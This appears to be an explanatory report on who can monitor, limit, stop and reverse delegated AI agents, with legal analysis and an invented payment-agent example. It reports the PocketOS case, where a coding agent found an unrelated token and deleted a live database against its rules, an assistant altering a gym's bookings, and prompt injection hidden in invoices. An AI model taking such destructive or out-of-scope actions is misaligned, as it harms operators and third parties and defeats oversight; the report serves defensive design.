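# Control and oversight of delegated AI agents: who can intervene, and who has a legal duty to supervise

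## What a delegated AI agent is and who can intervene in it

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that plans and takes actions through tools, over several steps, to reach a goal someone set. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers, screen job applications and process invoices, and individuals use them to book restaurants or shop. Whoever delegates the task usually sees the result and perhaps a few of the steps. Someone still has to be able to monitor the agent, keep it within limits, stop it and repair any damage it causes. If no one does, courts and regulators have to determine who was responsible for doing so.

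There is no generally agreed definition of an AI agent, and the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act does not define the term. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a compliance guide for companies that supply agents, instead uses five features to describe them. The software splits a goal into sub-tasks, calls outside programs, carries out intermediate steps without a person approving each one, changes something outside itself (such as by sending an email or making a payment), and adjusts its plan to the results. The ability to change something outside itself matters most for oversight, because a bad plan does no harm if the software never acts on it.

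### How an agent works

*Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), by the large model developer Anthropic, divides an agent into a model, a harness, tools and an environment. The model is a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text. It takes in text and returns text, so it cannot move money by itself. The harness is the software around the model. United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) defines it broadly as the scaffold through which a model receives context, proposes actions, uses tools, keeps track of its work and affects things outside itself.

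The model proposes an action by returning text that amounts to "pay this supplier $500", and ordinary code then passes the request to a payment tool or refuses it. A spending cap in that code holds even when the model's output is wrong, but a cap stated only in the model's instructions fails if the model doesn't follow them.

Tools are the programs the agent can call, such as a database search or a bank's payment service. The agent usually calls them through an API, which lets one program send requests to another. Many tools require a credential, which is a password, key or token that gives the agent access. The bank treats a request with a valid credential as coming from the account holder. The environment is where the agent runs, and it determines which files, websites and systems the agent can reach.

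These parts work in a loop in which the agent plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts and repeats until it finishes the task or needs a person. Anthropic's example is a claim for travel expenses. The agent transcribes each receipt, picks out the amount and the vendor, assigns a category and submits the claim through the company's system. The system then flags a hotel bill for exceeding the nightly cap. The agent does not know the cap, so it may pause and ask whether to fetch the expense policy from a shared drive before it tries again. Nobody programmed that step in advance, so a reviewer who reads an agent's code beforehand can learn only part of what it will do.

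A chatbot answers and waits for a person to decide whether to act on the answer, so someone has a chance to catch an error before it has consequences. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, describes the difference between such tools and agents as one between "copilots" and "autopilots". The line is less clear in actual products. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which catalogued 30 widely used agents as they stood at the end of 2025, notes that one chat window may now cover everything from answering a question to acting on websites. Its users may not realise which request will have consequences. People configure business agents step by step, with close control over each choice, but many of these agents then run by themselves whenever an email arrives or a database entry changes.

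"Agent" also has an older meaning in law: a person or company with authority to act for another, the principal. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of US common law, that relationship arises when one person agrees that another shall act on their behalf and under their control, and the other consents. Software cannot legally consent. The *Restatement*, as quoted by Kolt, calls computer programs "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". It qualifies this with "at present", and some scholars disagree, arguing that the law should treat a computer doing a human agent's work like a human agent. English law starts from a similar premise. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's draft statement on AI harms assumes that AI has no legal personality and so cannot itself be liable. The Taskforce's statements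 do not bind courts.

An AI agent has no duties to breach and no assets to pay with, so any claim has to be brought against the people and companies involved with it. Whether its acts bind the business that uses it is a separate question.

### An invented example: the payment agent

Nannini and colleagues describe accounting agents that extract data from PDF invoices, check them against purchase orders, route them for approval and trigger payment through a bank's API. The following invented case involves an agent of this kind.

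A hypothetical bookkeeping firm uses an AI agent to pay its clients' suppliers from the clients' own bank accounts. The agent reads each invoice, matches it to an order and instructs the bank to pay. It works round the clock and makes 2,000 payments a day, or about one every 43 seconds. The average payment is $500, so the total is $1 million on an ordinary day.

Then a fault makes the agent pay ten times what is due, raising the average payment from $500 to $5,000. In six hours the agent makes 500 payments and pays out $2.5 million, when the clients owed only $250,000. The excess is $2.25 million, or $6,250 a minute. A fault that begins after the staff have gone home could easily run for six hours.

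Each of these hypothetical payments looks regular because the supplier is real, the invoice exists and the credential is valid. The error could have many causes. For example, the model may have misread a decimal point, an update to the bank connection may have shifted one, the agent's designer may have left out a check, or the firm may have set up a template badly. Suppliers who did nothing wrong now hold the money, and the clients are short of it.

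### The actors

The fullest public list of the parties involved with an AI agent comes from *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper on private law from Singapore's regulator for digital technology, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). The paper grew out of discussions IMDA convened among more than 20 people from government, universities, law firms and companies, including staff of OpenAI, Google and Meta. It has no binding force, and it presents its seven categories as archetypes rather than tight legal definitions.

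The *model developer* trains the underlying model. The *tooling provider* supplies the tools the agent calls, in the invented case the connection to the bank. The *platform provider* runs the platform on which others build agents. The *system provider* builds the agent from a model, tools and instructions and supplies it to customers. The *deployer* uses the agent for its own purposes, as the bookkeeping firm does. The *user* is the individual who gives the agent its task, here an employee of the firm. A *third party* is anyone affected who neither supplied nor used the agent. The overpaid suppliers and the clients are both third parties, although only the clients have a contract with the firm.

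IMDA's working annex divides the roles further, separating the company that supplies the software for coordinating multi-step work from whoever runs that software day to day. Running it can include pausing and rolling back workflows.

The list of those who can intervene should also include the regulator and the owner of any website or service that the agent uses, such as the bank. IMDA's group came close to including such owners when it considered a hypothetical agent that breaks into a cloud storage company. It classed the company as a third party, but noted that agents were actively using its systems and asked whether such owners should guard against agents in particular. The bank differs from an overpaid supplier because every payment passes through its systems and it can refuse one. The regulator doesn't operate any of the systems involved, but it can give orders to those who do.

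### Four kinds of intervention, and who has them

A means of intervention is any technical or legal power over what an agent does, and there are four kinds. To *monitor* is to observe the agent's actions, live or through records. To *limit* is to set bounds before it acts, such as a spending cap, a list of permitted payees, or an approval point where the agent must wait for a person's consent. To *stop* is to halt it while it works, preferably in a safe state, where it causes no further harm. To *reverse* is to undo what it did or, where that is impossible, to compensate for it, for example by obtaining a repayment.

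The table applies these to the invented payment agent. It assumes that a different company or person fills each role and that the model runs on its developer's servers. It builds on IMDA's lists of what each actor does and does not control. IMDA gives no reaction times, so those in the last column are estimates based on each actor's position.

| Actor | Monitor | Limit | Stop | Reverse | What it cannot see | How fast |
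|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Text entering and leaving its model | Training, output filters, terms of use | Cuts off access to the model | No | The bank accounts; what was really owed | Minutes, once someone raises the alarm |
| Tooling provider | Calls to its tool | Access rules, caps on the rate of calls | Blocks calls | Only if the tool has a cancel function | Why the agent made a call | Instantly by automatic rule, otherwise minutes to hours |
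| Platform provider | Activity on its platform | Terms of use; which models and add-ons it hosts | Suspends an account | Rarely | What the finished agent does for the business | Hours |
| System provider | Logs, if it hosts the agent | Design, instructions, choice of tools, approval features | Suspends the service | Only through functions it built in | Quality of the deployer's data; how far staff rely on the agent | Minutes, if it has staff on call |
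| Deployer | Logs, invoices and accounts side by side | Permissions, credentials, spending caps, approval points | Uses a stop control or withdraws credentials | Asks for money back, corrects the books | The model's inner workings; much of the system's design | Seconds to minutes after a person notices |
| User | Whatever the screen shows | Wording of the task, approvals | Uses a stop button, if there is one | Little without the deployer | Most of what lies behind the screen | Seconds while watching, otherwise the next working day |
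| Owner of the service used (the bank) | Requests that reach its own system | Transaction limits, access rules | Refuses requests, blocks a credential | Sometimes, by recalling a payment | The agent's instructions; often, that software sent the request | Instantly by automatic rule |
| Third party | Effects on itself | No | Only by complaining | Can return money it received | Nearly everything | After the harm |
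| Regulator | Reports, and records it demands | Rules and orders | Orders withdrawal or restricted access | Orders others to correct | Day-to-day operation | Slowest: it must learn of the case and investigate |

Several ways of intervening depend on a choice someone else made earlier. For example, the deployer can press a stop control only if the system provider built one. Staufer and colleagues found a documented way to pause or stop in 20 of their 30 agents. Four had none on record although they run autonomously, and on some business platforms the only option was to stop every agent at once or withdraw the whole deployment. With two of the five browser agents, a user who had sent off a request could not easily steer the agent until it finished. Monitoring was also limited, with 12 of the 30 agents offering no view of usage, or only a notice when the customer hit a limit. These counts come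 from public documents and correspondence with the companies, not from product tests. Some agents may therefore have undocumented controls, though these are of little help to a buyer who needs to stop an agent and cannot find out how.

The service owner may not know that it is dealing with an agent. Six of the 30 agents explicitly identify themselves to websites as an ordinary Chrome browser on a home or local connection, so the site takes them for human visitors. Seven publish stable identifying details that a site can check. Only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signs each request cryptographically, which lets the receiving site verify where it came from. In the invented case, the bank sees only the firm's credential, so it can't tell that the sender is software unless the firm has told it.

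How much information an actor needs to catch a fault depends on the fault. Of the companies, only the invented firm has both the invoice and the payment, so it is the natural place to check that they agree. But a tenfold jump in the average payment would also show up in the tooling provider's traffic and in the bank's, and either company could catch it with a crude alarm, without knowing what a client owed. If the fault had sent the right amounts to the wrong suppliers, totals and averages would have looked normal at both, and only a check on the payee would have caught it.

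### When the table changes

If the model runs on the developer's servers, every step of the agent's loop sends a request there. The developer can monitor those requests, as Anthropic does to block attacks, and can refuse to answer them. Refusing is a powerful but clumsy way to intervene. The account with the developer probably belongs to the system provider, not the bookkeeping firm, so cutting it off would also halt the agents of all the provider's other customers. It might also stop the agent partway through a batch, with some payments sent but not yet recorded. And it might not stop the payments at all, since an agent set to switch to a second model when the first fails would keep making them. Nine of the 30 agents in the index explicitly let the customer choose among models from different companies.

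Other developers publish their model's weights, the numbers produced by training that determine how the model behaves. Anyone can then download and run a copy. According to IMDA's annex, a developer can cut off access to a model it serves through an API, but not to one that others have downloaded. The developer also can't see the downloaded copy's traffic or control how others retrain it, which may weaken its built-in safeguards. The licence terms still apply, but the developer can't enforce them by switching the model off. The technical powers in the top row of the table pass to whoever runs the copy. That may be the deployer or a hosting company that rents out the machines, in which case the table needs another row. A deployer that runs its own copy doesn't risk a supplier suddenly changing or withdrawing the model, but it must be able to switch the model off itself.

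In the third variation, one company holds several roles. OpenAI supplies both the model and the surrounding software of ChatGPT Agent and can see how people use it, so it can coordinate safeguards from training through to the moment a user approves a purchase. HubSpot, a business software company, relies on OpenAI's models for its Breeze product, which lets customers assemble their own agents and leaves much of the configuration to them. Most agents in the index are more like HubSpot's than OpenAI's, and almost all depend on three families of models, GPT, Claude and Gemini, so a fault or an outage in one family can affect many agents at once. Merging roles removes handovers, but it also removes a second company that might have noticed a problem and leaves the customer facing a single supplier that holds nearly all the information. Staufer and colleagues also find that every company they studied,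 including those that combine roles, has limited control over what happens between its agent and outside tools.

A deployer can also hold more than one role. If the hypothetical bookkeeping firm built the agent in-house, IMDA would count it as a platform or system provider as well as the deployer. The firm could then add any check it liked, but it would have no separate system provider to share the blame with.

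### Divided control and what contracts can do about it

The powers to intervene in an agent are spread across separate companies, which rarely have the knowledge needed to use them. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, call this a "many-hands problem" because responsibility, control and knowledge are divided and no participant has the whole picture. The model developer cannot foresee risks that arise only when someone connects its model to particular tools in a particular business. The deployer knows the business but cannot inspect the model. Staufer and colleagues say that neither HubSpot nor its customers fully control, or can see into, what the other contributes.

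In the invented case, the agent could keep making payments even though the bank, the system provider, the model developer and the firm each have a way to intervene. At two in the morning, the bank's software detects unusually large payments and sends an alert to the contact on file, which is the firm's office inbox. The system provider's dashboard shows the same jump. Its engineer could suspend the agent, but does not know whether the clients owe these sums, and worries that suspension would leave suppliers unpaid and put the provider in breach of its service terms. The model developer could cut off access but has not been alerted. The firm has the right and the reason to stop the agent, but everyone there is asleep.

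Divided control also has advantages. A bank limit that works independently of the firm's own settings can catch an error that those settings let through, and Staufer and colleagues acknowledge that companies that cannot see each other's work may build sturdier safeguards as a result. I would give that argument considerable weight for payments, where the bank is a separate institution with its own records.

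 The check does its work only if someone has chosen the threshold and settled who answers the alert.

Legislation fills some of the gaps. The EU AI Act gives separate duties to model providers, system providers and deployers, and authorities can order a system off the market. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that toolmakers are neither model providers nor system providers under the Act, even though an agent's capabilities and risks depend heavily on its tools. The Act relies mainly on contracts between toolmakers and the companies that build high-risk systems. The EU's AI Office may draft voluntary model terms for these contracts, but Gardhouse and colleagues are unsure that this will secure the necessary information and technical cooperation.

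Much therefore depends on what the companies have agreed. A useful contract between the invented firm and the system provider would name who watches the agent at which hours and who may suspend it without asking first. It would also protect a provider that suspends the agent in good faith, give the firm access to the logs, and settle who bears a loss while the cause is still unknown. Contracts can even create a power to reverse what an agent has done. IMDA gives the example of a company whose agents buy goods all week while people review the purchases only once a week. The company could negotiate with sellers for a right to cancel any purchase within that week.

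Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, also want suppliers and users to divide liability by contract, because suppliers cannot anticipate how customers will use an agent. But they say legislators and courts must first make clear who is liable when a contract doesn't specify this, because otherwise the parties have no baseline to bargain from. Unequal bargaining power is another difficulty, since a large supplier can state that agents sometimes behave unexpectedly and leave the customer to accept the risk. If every company in the chain does the same, the risk ends up with the user. Singapore and some other jurisdictions restrict such disclaimers in certain cases.

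### Basic legal terms

A contract ordinarily binds only those who made it, a rule called privity. The invented firm's clients are not parties to its agreement with the system provider, so they generally cannot enforce the protections in it. They can sue the firm under their own contract with it. To sue anyone else, they need to rely on tort law, which covers civil wrongs other than breach of contract, and usually on the tort of negligence.

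Three elements of negligence matter throughout this subject. A *duty of care* is a legal obligation to take reasonable care not to harm a particular person or group. Whether it exists depends partly on whether harm was foreseeable and how close the relationship between the parties was. *Breach* means falling below the standard of care, the level of precaution the law expects of a reasonable person in the same position. *Causation* means that the breach produced the loss.

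Two further terms describe liability that does not depend on the defendant's own carelessness. *Vicarious liability* is liability for a wrong committed by someone else, typically an employee. It differs from negligent supervision, where the employer is liable for its own failure to supervise the employee. *Strict liability*, which many legal systems apply to defective products, is liability for harm without proof of carelessness.

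Most of IMDA's group thought that existing law, perhaps with some adaptation, could deal with many cases involving agents. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce takes a similar view of English law in its final statement, according to a law firm's summary, Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026). IMDA's group expected the difficulty to be practical. To win in negligence against the system provider, the hypothetical clients would have to show that the provider owed them a duty, that it failed to do something a reasonable provider would have done, and that this failure, rather than the model, the bank connection or the firm's template, turned $500 into $5,000. The companies they would be suing hold most of the evidence for that.

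## Limiting what an agent may do before it starts

The hypothetical bookkeeping firm could avoid much of that dispute by restricting the agent before it makes its first payment. An old rule in computer security, *least privilege*, gives a person or program only the access that the task requires. To apply it to an agent, the deployer first lists every external action the agent can take, then removes the tools the agent does not need, issues narrow and short-lived credentials, separates test systems from live ones, limits money and volume of activity, and finally records who authorised what.

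The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, calls strict adherence to least privilege critical. It also advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, that advice rules out an agent that pays suppliers from clients' accounts, and a firm that deploys one anyway is relying heavily on the limits it sets on what the agent may do.

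### Listing actions and removing tools

Nannini and colleagues say the foundational task for a company that supplies agents in the EU is to make an exhaustive inventory of each agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. A deployer needs an inventory too, and it should cover everything the agent's tools and credentials allow, which is usually more than the task description includes. The hypothetical firm wants its agent to pay approved invoices, but the bank's API might let the same credential add a payee, change a supplier's account number or raise the daily limit. If a person adds each new supplier by hand, the agent doesn't need those functions, and without them it can't send money to anyone the firm has never approved.

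An agent can affect strangers by taking actions that nobody thought to list. In a notice of 11 August 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate drew attention to an assistant that a user had asked to book gym classes. The assistant changed the gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not reverse the removal.

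Removing a tool is the simplest limit. Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, describes how the software company Prisma removed the reset command from its database product so that coding agents could not call it. This is a vendor's account of its own product, but the principle seems right. However, many coding agents have a command line, a general-purpose tool that can send almost any request to any service. With that and a valid password, an agent can often get the same result without the missing tool.

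### Instructions and enforced limits

The model processes an instruction in the prompt as text, along with the task, the invoice and the results of earlier steps. Training makes models follow instructions most of the time, but nothing guarantees that they will. A dishonest supplier could hide a sentence in an invoice instructing the agent to ignore its cap. This attack, called prompt injection, works because the model receives both the firm's rule and the supplier's sentence as text.

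A cap in the payment tool's code still works, because the code checks only the amount, but the agent must not be able to edit that code or its settings. A coding agent that can edit the file containing its cap can raise or remove the cap.

Ordinary code can enforce only what it can compute, such as an amount, a list of payees or a time of day. It can't enforce "ask the client if an invoice looks odd" or "prefer a fix that someone can undo", which call for judgement and are better given as instructions. Instructions make harmful attempts rarer, while enforced limits reduce the damage from those that still happen. A firm should therefore set enforced limits on any action it could not accept going wrong, such as a large payment or a deletion, and use instructions for priorities, tone and when to ask.

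### Credentials and agent identifiers

A narrow credential covers few operations on few resources. One of the permissions in Cloudflare's *Granular API token permissions* (2026) lets a token revoke users' active sessions without letting it change the organisation's settings more broadly. Other services don't offer credentials this narrow. Datta (2026) explains in *Railway's security incident* that anyone with the connection string for a Prisma Postgres database can read and write all of it, because Prisma provides no way to make the credential read-only or restrict it to certain tables. In such cases the deployer can keep the broad credential in a separate program that passes on only permitted requests, so that the agent never holds it.

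The argument for short-lived credentials is that credentials can be stolen. In October 2026 an attacker broke into Railway, a company that hosts other firms' software and databases. *Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026) says that the attacker obtained and decrypted stored customer variables from up to 1.85% of workspaces, or about 100,000. Such variables often hold database passwords and API keys. A stolen key works until it expires or someone replaces it, so a key that expires after an hour gives an attacker little time to use it.

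The service should also check permissions at every request. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a fictional procurement agent with broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. Its owner reviewed that access only at deployment, so an attacker who takes over a minor tool connected to the agent can approve payments without setting off an alert. The logs look normal because a trusted agent made the requests.

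An *agent identifier* is a name or number that belongs to one agent and that a service can verify. If the invented firm's agent logs in with an employee's password, neither the firm nor the bank can easily tell the agent's actions from the employee's. If the agent has its own identifier, it can have tighter limits than the employee, and the firm can withdraw the agent's credential in an emergency without locking out staff.

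A *delegated credential* also shows which user the agent acts for, what permissions it has and when they expire. The usual standard is OAuth. The user logs in at the service and sees which permissions the agent's software requests. If the user approves, the service issues a code, which the software exchanges for a token. The agent never receives the user's password. Railway (2026) introduced such a login in January. Before that, customers had to create a key by hand, paste it into the other company's platform and hope they had set the permissions correctly.

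Standards for agents are still unsettled. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) consider adapting OAuth and SPIFFE, a framework that issues cryptographic identities to running programs. They ask how to establish least privilege for an agent whose required actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed". The draft drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. Establishing least privilege is hard for a coding agent, which may need almost anything, but much easier for the payment agent, which performs the same few actions all day.

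### Passing permissions to sub-agents

Some agents create other agents to handle parts of a task. A sub-agent's permissions should then be a subset of its creator's. If P(*a*) is the set of permissions that agent *a* holds, and *a* creates *b*, the rule is:

P(*b*) ⊆ P(*a*)

If *b* creates *c* under the same rule, P(*c*) ⊆ P(*b*) ⊆ P(*a*), so no sub-agent, however far down the chain, can gain a permission that the first agent lacked. Suppose the payment agent may read invoices, read purchase orders and create payments. It creates a sub-agent to transcribe a batch of invoices and lets it only read invoices. A malicious instruction hidden in an invoice cannot make the sub-agent pay anyone, but it can make the sub-agent report a false amount, so the payment agent has to check the amount against the purchase order before paying.

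The subset rule is not enough for spending limits. If an agent with a cap of $50,000 an hour creates five sub-agents with the same cap, none has a higher limit than its creator, but together they can spend $250,000 an hour. The sub-agents' caps plus whatever the creator keeps must not exceed the creator's original cap. In practice, the simplest method is to count every payment against one shared total.

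The theoretical paper *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026) includes "authority containment" in its framework for delegated agency. It also points out that whoever assigns a sub-task may not be the principal the work is ultimately for. The sub-agent's credential should therefore identify both the payment agent and the firm.

The subset rule also does not cover requests in the other direction, from someone with few permissions to an agent with many. Security specialists call this the *confused deputy* problem. In another of the Australian Signals Directorate's scenarios, a malicious insider outside the privileged IT group asks an update agent to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent has broad write access, so it deletes the logs. The remedy is to limit a request from *r* to agent *a* to the permissions they share, P(*r*) ∩ P(*a*).

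### Test and live systems: the PocketOS deletion

Developers try out changes in a *staging* environment, a test version of the live system, where a mistake should harm nobody. The separation works only if an agent in staging can't reach the live system. At PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental businesses, an agent working in staging was able to reach the live system.

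Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates the incident to 24 April 2026. PocketOS was using Cursor, Anysphere's coding agent, with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, says the agent hit a credential mismatch during a routine task in staging and tried to fix it by deleting a *volume*, a block of storage at Railway. It searched for an API token, found one in a file unrelated to the task, and sent a single request from the command line. The request deleted the volume, which held the live database, in nine seconds.

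PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web domains. Crane says the company had no idea that the token could also delete volumes, and that every Railway token was "effectively root", meaning it had unrestricted access. Railway's account differs. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab describes four levels of access and says that PocketOS's token had the broadest, which covered the whole account. Abdelwahab concedes, however, that the process for creating a token did not make the right choice obvious.

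Both sides seem partly right. Railway's *Public API* documentation describes project tokens that work in only one environment, so a token for staging alone should have protected the live database. But this restricts where a token works, and Crane also complained about which operations it permits. A user who asked about read-only access in a Railway forum thread, mariocodesforfun's *API Token Read Only Access*, learned that tokens inherit the user's own access, so limiting the token meant limiting the user. PocketOS probably needed its token for the domains of its live service. Even a token confined to the live environment could presumably have deleted the volume there, so PocketOS needed one that could only change domains.

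Railway's system also lacked a limit. It delayed deletions made through its dashboard by 48 hours but carried out those made through the API immediately. Railway has since applied the delay to both.

Crane says that Cursor's built-in prompt and PocketOS's own project rules both prohibited destructive commands that nobody had requested. The deletion shows that these instructions failed, and Crane concludes that "System prompts are advisory, not enforcing." When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent listed the rules it had broken, which news reports called a confession. Live Science cautions that a model generates such text from patterns in its training data and the conversation, so the list is poor evidence of why the agent acted as it did.

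Some critics said that PocketOS had given the agent too much access. Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds* quotes Crane's reply: "Didn't give it access, it found it". The distinction doesn't matter for setting limits, because an agent that can read the files on a machine can use every credential in them. The inventory of its actions therefore has to include whatever those credentials allow.

Railway stored the volume's backups in the same volume, and the most recent copy PocketOS could initially recover was three months old. On the Saturday, people were arriving to collect cars from PocketOS's customers, who had no record of the bookings. Euronews' *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (2026) reported an outage of more than 30 hours. PocketOS restored the old copy and began rebuilding bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. On 27 April, Crane announced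 that Railway had recovered the data, apparently in full according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). The incident still caused several days of disruption and a great deal of manual work. Crane's long post predates the recovery, so retellings based on it alone overstate the loss.

The hypothetical bookkeeping firm should test its agent on a machine that holds no live credentials, using sample invoices and a test version of the bank's service. This would catch a badly set-up template but miss a fault introduced by a later update to the live bank connection, so the firm also needs limits on the live system.

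### Caps on volume and money

Agents can do damage faster than anyone can react. *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that a coding agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds, or nearly 480 a second. A cap of 100 deletions would have stopped it within the first second. The same cap would not have helped PocketOS, where one request did all the damage. The invented firm would need to cap the amount of money paid rather than the number of payments, because its agent keeps making the usual 83 or so payments an hour throughout the fault.

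Suppose the firm's payment tool halts all payments once they total $50,000 in an hour. Faulty payments average $5,000, so the tool stops after 10 of them, in about seven minutes. The clients owed $5,000 of the $50,000, so the overpayment is $45,000, compared with $2.25 million over a six-hour night without a cap.

This assumes the counter is at zero when the fault begins. A counter that always covers the previous 60 minutes does better because it already includes about $41,700 of ordinary payments. Each faulty payment adds $5,000 while an ordinary $500 payment drops out, so the counter trips after two faulty payments, with $9,000 overpaid.

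Ordinary business also comes close to the $50,000 cap, which is only 20% above the average hourly total. How often the cap halts the agent by mistake depends on how much the payments vary. If their standard deviation is $500, the same as their average, the total for 83 payments has a standard deviation of about $500 × √83, or $4,600. The cap is then 1.8 standard deviations above the average hourly total, and legitimate payments will exceed it in roughly one hour in 30. This will cause a false halt on most days, and staff who restart the agent that often will soon do so without checking.

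The table compares three caps, assuming that the counter resets every hour and the fault starts at the beginning of an hour. It also includes a milder fault that doubles each payment.

| Hourly cap | Tenfold fault | Doubling fault | False halts |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | Stops after 7 minutes, $45,000 overpaid | Stops after 36 minutes, $25,000 overpaid | Most days |
| $60,000 | Stops after 9 minutes, $54,000 overpaid | Stops after 43 minutes, $30,000 overpaid | Once or twice a year at most |
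| $100,000 | Stops after 14 minutes, $90,000 overpaid | Never stops, about $41,700 overpaid every hour | Practically never |

On these assumptions, $60,000 is better than $50,000, because it removes nearly all the false halts and adds $9,000 to the loss from a tenfold fault. But the assumptions spread payments evenly over the day and the month, and real invoices tend to bunch. If the flow doubles on the last day of the month, a $60,000 cap will halt honest payments in every hour of that day. The firm should look up its busiest hours over the past year and set the cap somewhat above them, with a separate cap for month-end. It should then check that it could bear the loss, which for a tenfold fault is nine-tenths of the cap. If it could not, it needs a more precise control than an hourly cap.

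The doubling fault supports the same conclusion, since under the $100,000 cap it could run all night and cost $250,000 in six hours. A rule that refuses any payment larger than its purchase order would stop either fault at the first payment, without wrongly halting payments on a busy day. The rule would not catch an error introduced after the check, for instance if the bank connection shifted a decimal point, so the firm also needs a cap at the bank.

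### Recording who authorised what

For every permission and cap, the firm should record who granted it, to which agent, for what purpose, until when and on what grounds. To fill in this record, someone has to look up what a credential actually allows, which nobody at PocketOS had done for the domain token. If the invented firm has to show that it took reasonable care, a note explaining why it chose $60,000 will be better evidence than the number alone.

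A technical log can't replace that record. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) point out that current protocols can establish that an agent exists and had technical authorisation, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone validly granted the authority. They use this gap to argue for an agent registry of their own design, but one can accept that the gap exists without accepting the registry. A client might have authorised the hypothetical firm to pay only invoices that the client had approved, while the bank credential lets the agent pay any invoice. The bank would accept an unapproved payment as valid, and only the client's written authority would show that the firm had no right to make it. The firm should keep that written authority with the agent's permissions, and review both whenever the client, the tools or the model changes.

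## Approving and monitoring actions while an agent works

Many actions within the limits set in advance could still be wrong. If the hypothetical firm's agent tries to pay a regular supplier $9,000, the payment may be correct or the agent may have misread a $900 invoice, and a cap that permits $9,000 payments would allow it in either case.

The firm can have a person approve every action before it takes effect, approve only the risky ones, watch the agent live with the power to step in, or review its work afterwards. Products often combine these methods. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), OpenAI's browser agent Operator asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, requires the user to supervise actively on sensitive sites such as email, and declines some high-risk tasks. Amazon's Bedrock Agents can also return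 an action to a person to edit, which is more useful than a yes-or-no choice when a payment is due but the amount is wrong.

### Choosing a form of oversight

Reversibility is probably the most important criterion. An action that nobody can undo should wait for approval, because a checkpoint that comes after a payment "records consent too late" (Shi and DiFranzo, *When Agents Act Unwatched*, 2026). Such actions may be rare. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a model classified only 0.8% of nearly a million tool calls by customers' agents as irreversible. But almost half of all the calls were for software engineering, where developers usually keep earlier versions. The share could be higher for an agent that sends payments all day, because the firm can't count on getting the money back.

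The size of the possible harm also matters, and small actions can add up to a large harm. Baum, Kiener and colleagues argue in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) that approving each small action defeats the purpose of having an agent, while a periodic review may reveal a harmful pattern only after the harm has occurred. They want the principal to write down beforehand the rules the agent must follow and the conditions for a person to step in, then revise both after inspecting the results. For the invented firm, one condition might be "hold any payment above $2,000".

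An agent's speed limits what a person watching it live can do. The agent at PocketOS deleted the database in nine seconds, too fast for anyone to intervene. The payment agent sends a payment every 43 seconds, so an alert watcher could stop it after a few bad ones. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) notes that people can also contribute context and preferences that the agent lacks, and cites three experimental systems that performed better with a person involved than on their own.

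Finally, the reviewer must be able to judge the action from what the screen shows. A request to pay a supplier $5,000 looks fine unless the screen also shows that the invoice is for $500. If a reviewer can't tell a good action from a bad one, the firm should use an automatic check or a tighter limit instead.

| Form of oversight | Suits | Works badly when |
|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | A few actions that are hard to undo | There are so many that approving becomes a habit |
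| Approve risky actions only | Many routine actions, with a few that stand out by amount, payee or type | A harmful action looks routine |
| Watch live | Short tasks on sensitive systems, at a pace a person can follow | Nothing goes wrong for hours, or the harm takes seconds |
| Review afterwards | Actions that someone can cheaply undo | The harm is final or grows between reviews |

An approval is meaningful only if the reviewer has evidence, time and authority, and the action waits for a decision. In the invented firm, the reviewer needs to see the invoice and the purchase order, not just the agent's summary of them, and to have a couple of minutes for each payment. The reviewer must also be able to refuse a payment without a manager's permission or a reprimand for paying late. The payment must stay unsent until the reviewer approves it, even if nobody answers. Without these conditions,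 the reviewer can't supervise the agent, although the firm may still try to blame that person when something goes wrong.

### Review workload in the invented firm

Checking all 2,000 payments at two minutes each takes about 67 hours of work a day. The firm would need nine reviewers a day, working eight-hour shifts three at a time, with almost no breaks. To cover seven days a week with people who work five, it would need 13.

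Suppose the firm reviews only payments above $2,000, and these make up 4% of the total. Reviewing these 80 payments a day takes two hours and 40 minutes. They arrive at all hours, about one every 18 minutes, so the firm must either keep someone on duty at night or hold the night's large payments until morning. Holding them seems acceptable for most invoices, which are rarely due within hours.

The tenfold fault sends payments to review faster than one reviewer can check them. If every invoice is for more than $200, every faulty payment exceeds the $2,000 threshold, and 83 payments an hour need review instead of three or four. The reviewer can check 30 an hour, so the queue grows by 53 an hour and reaches about 320 after six hours.

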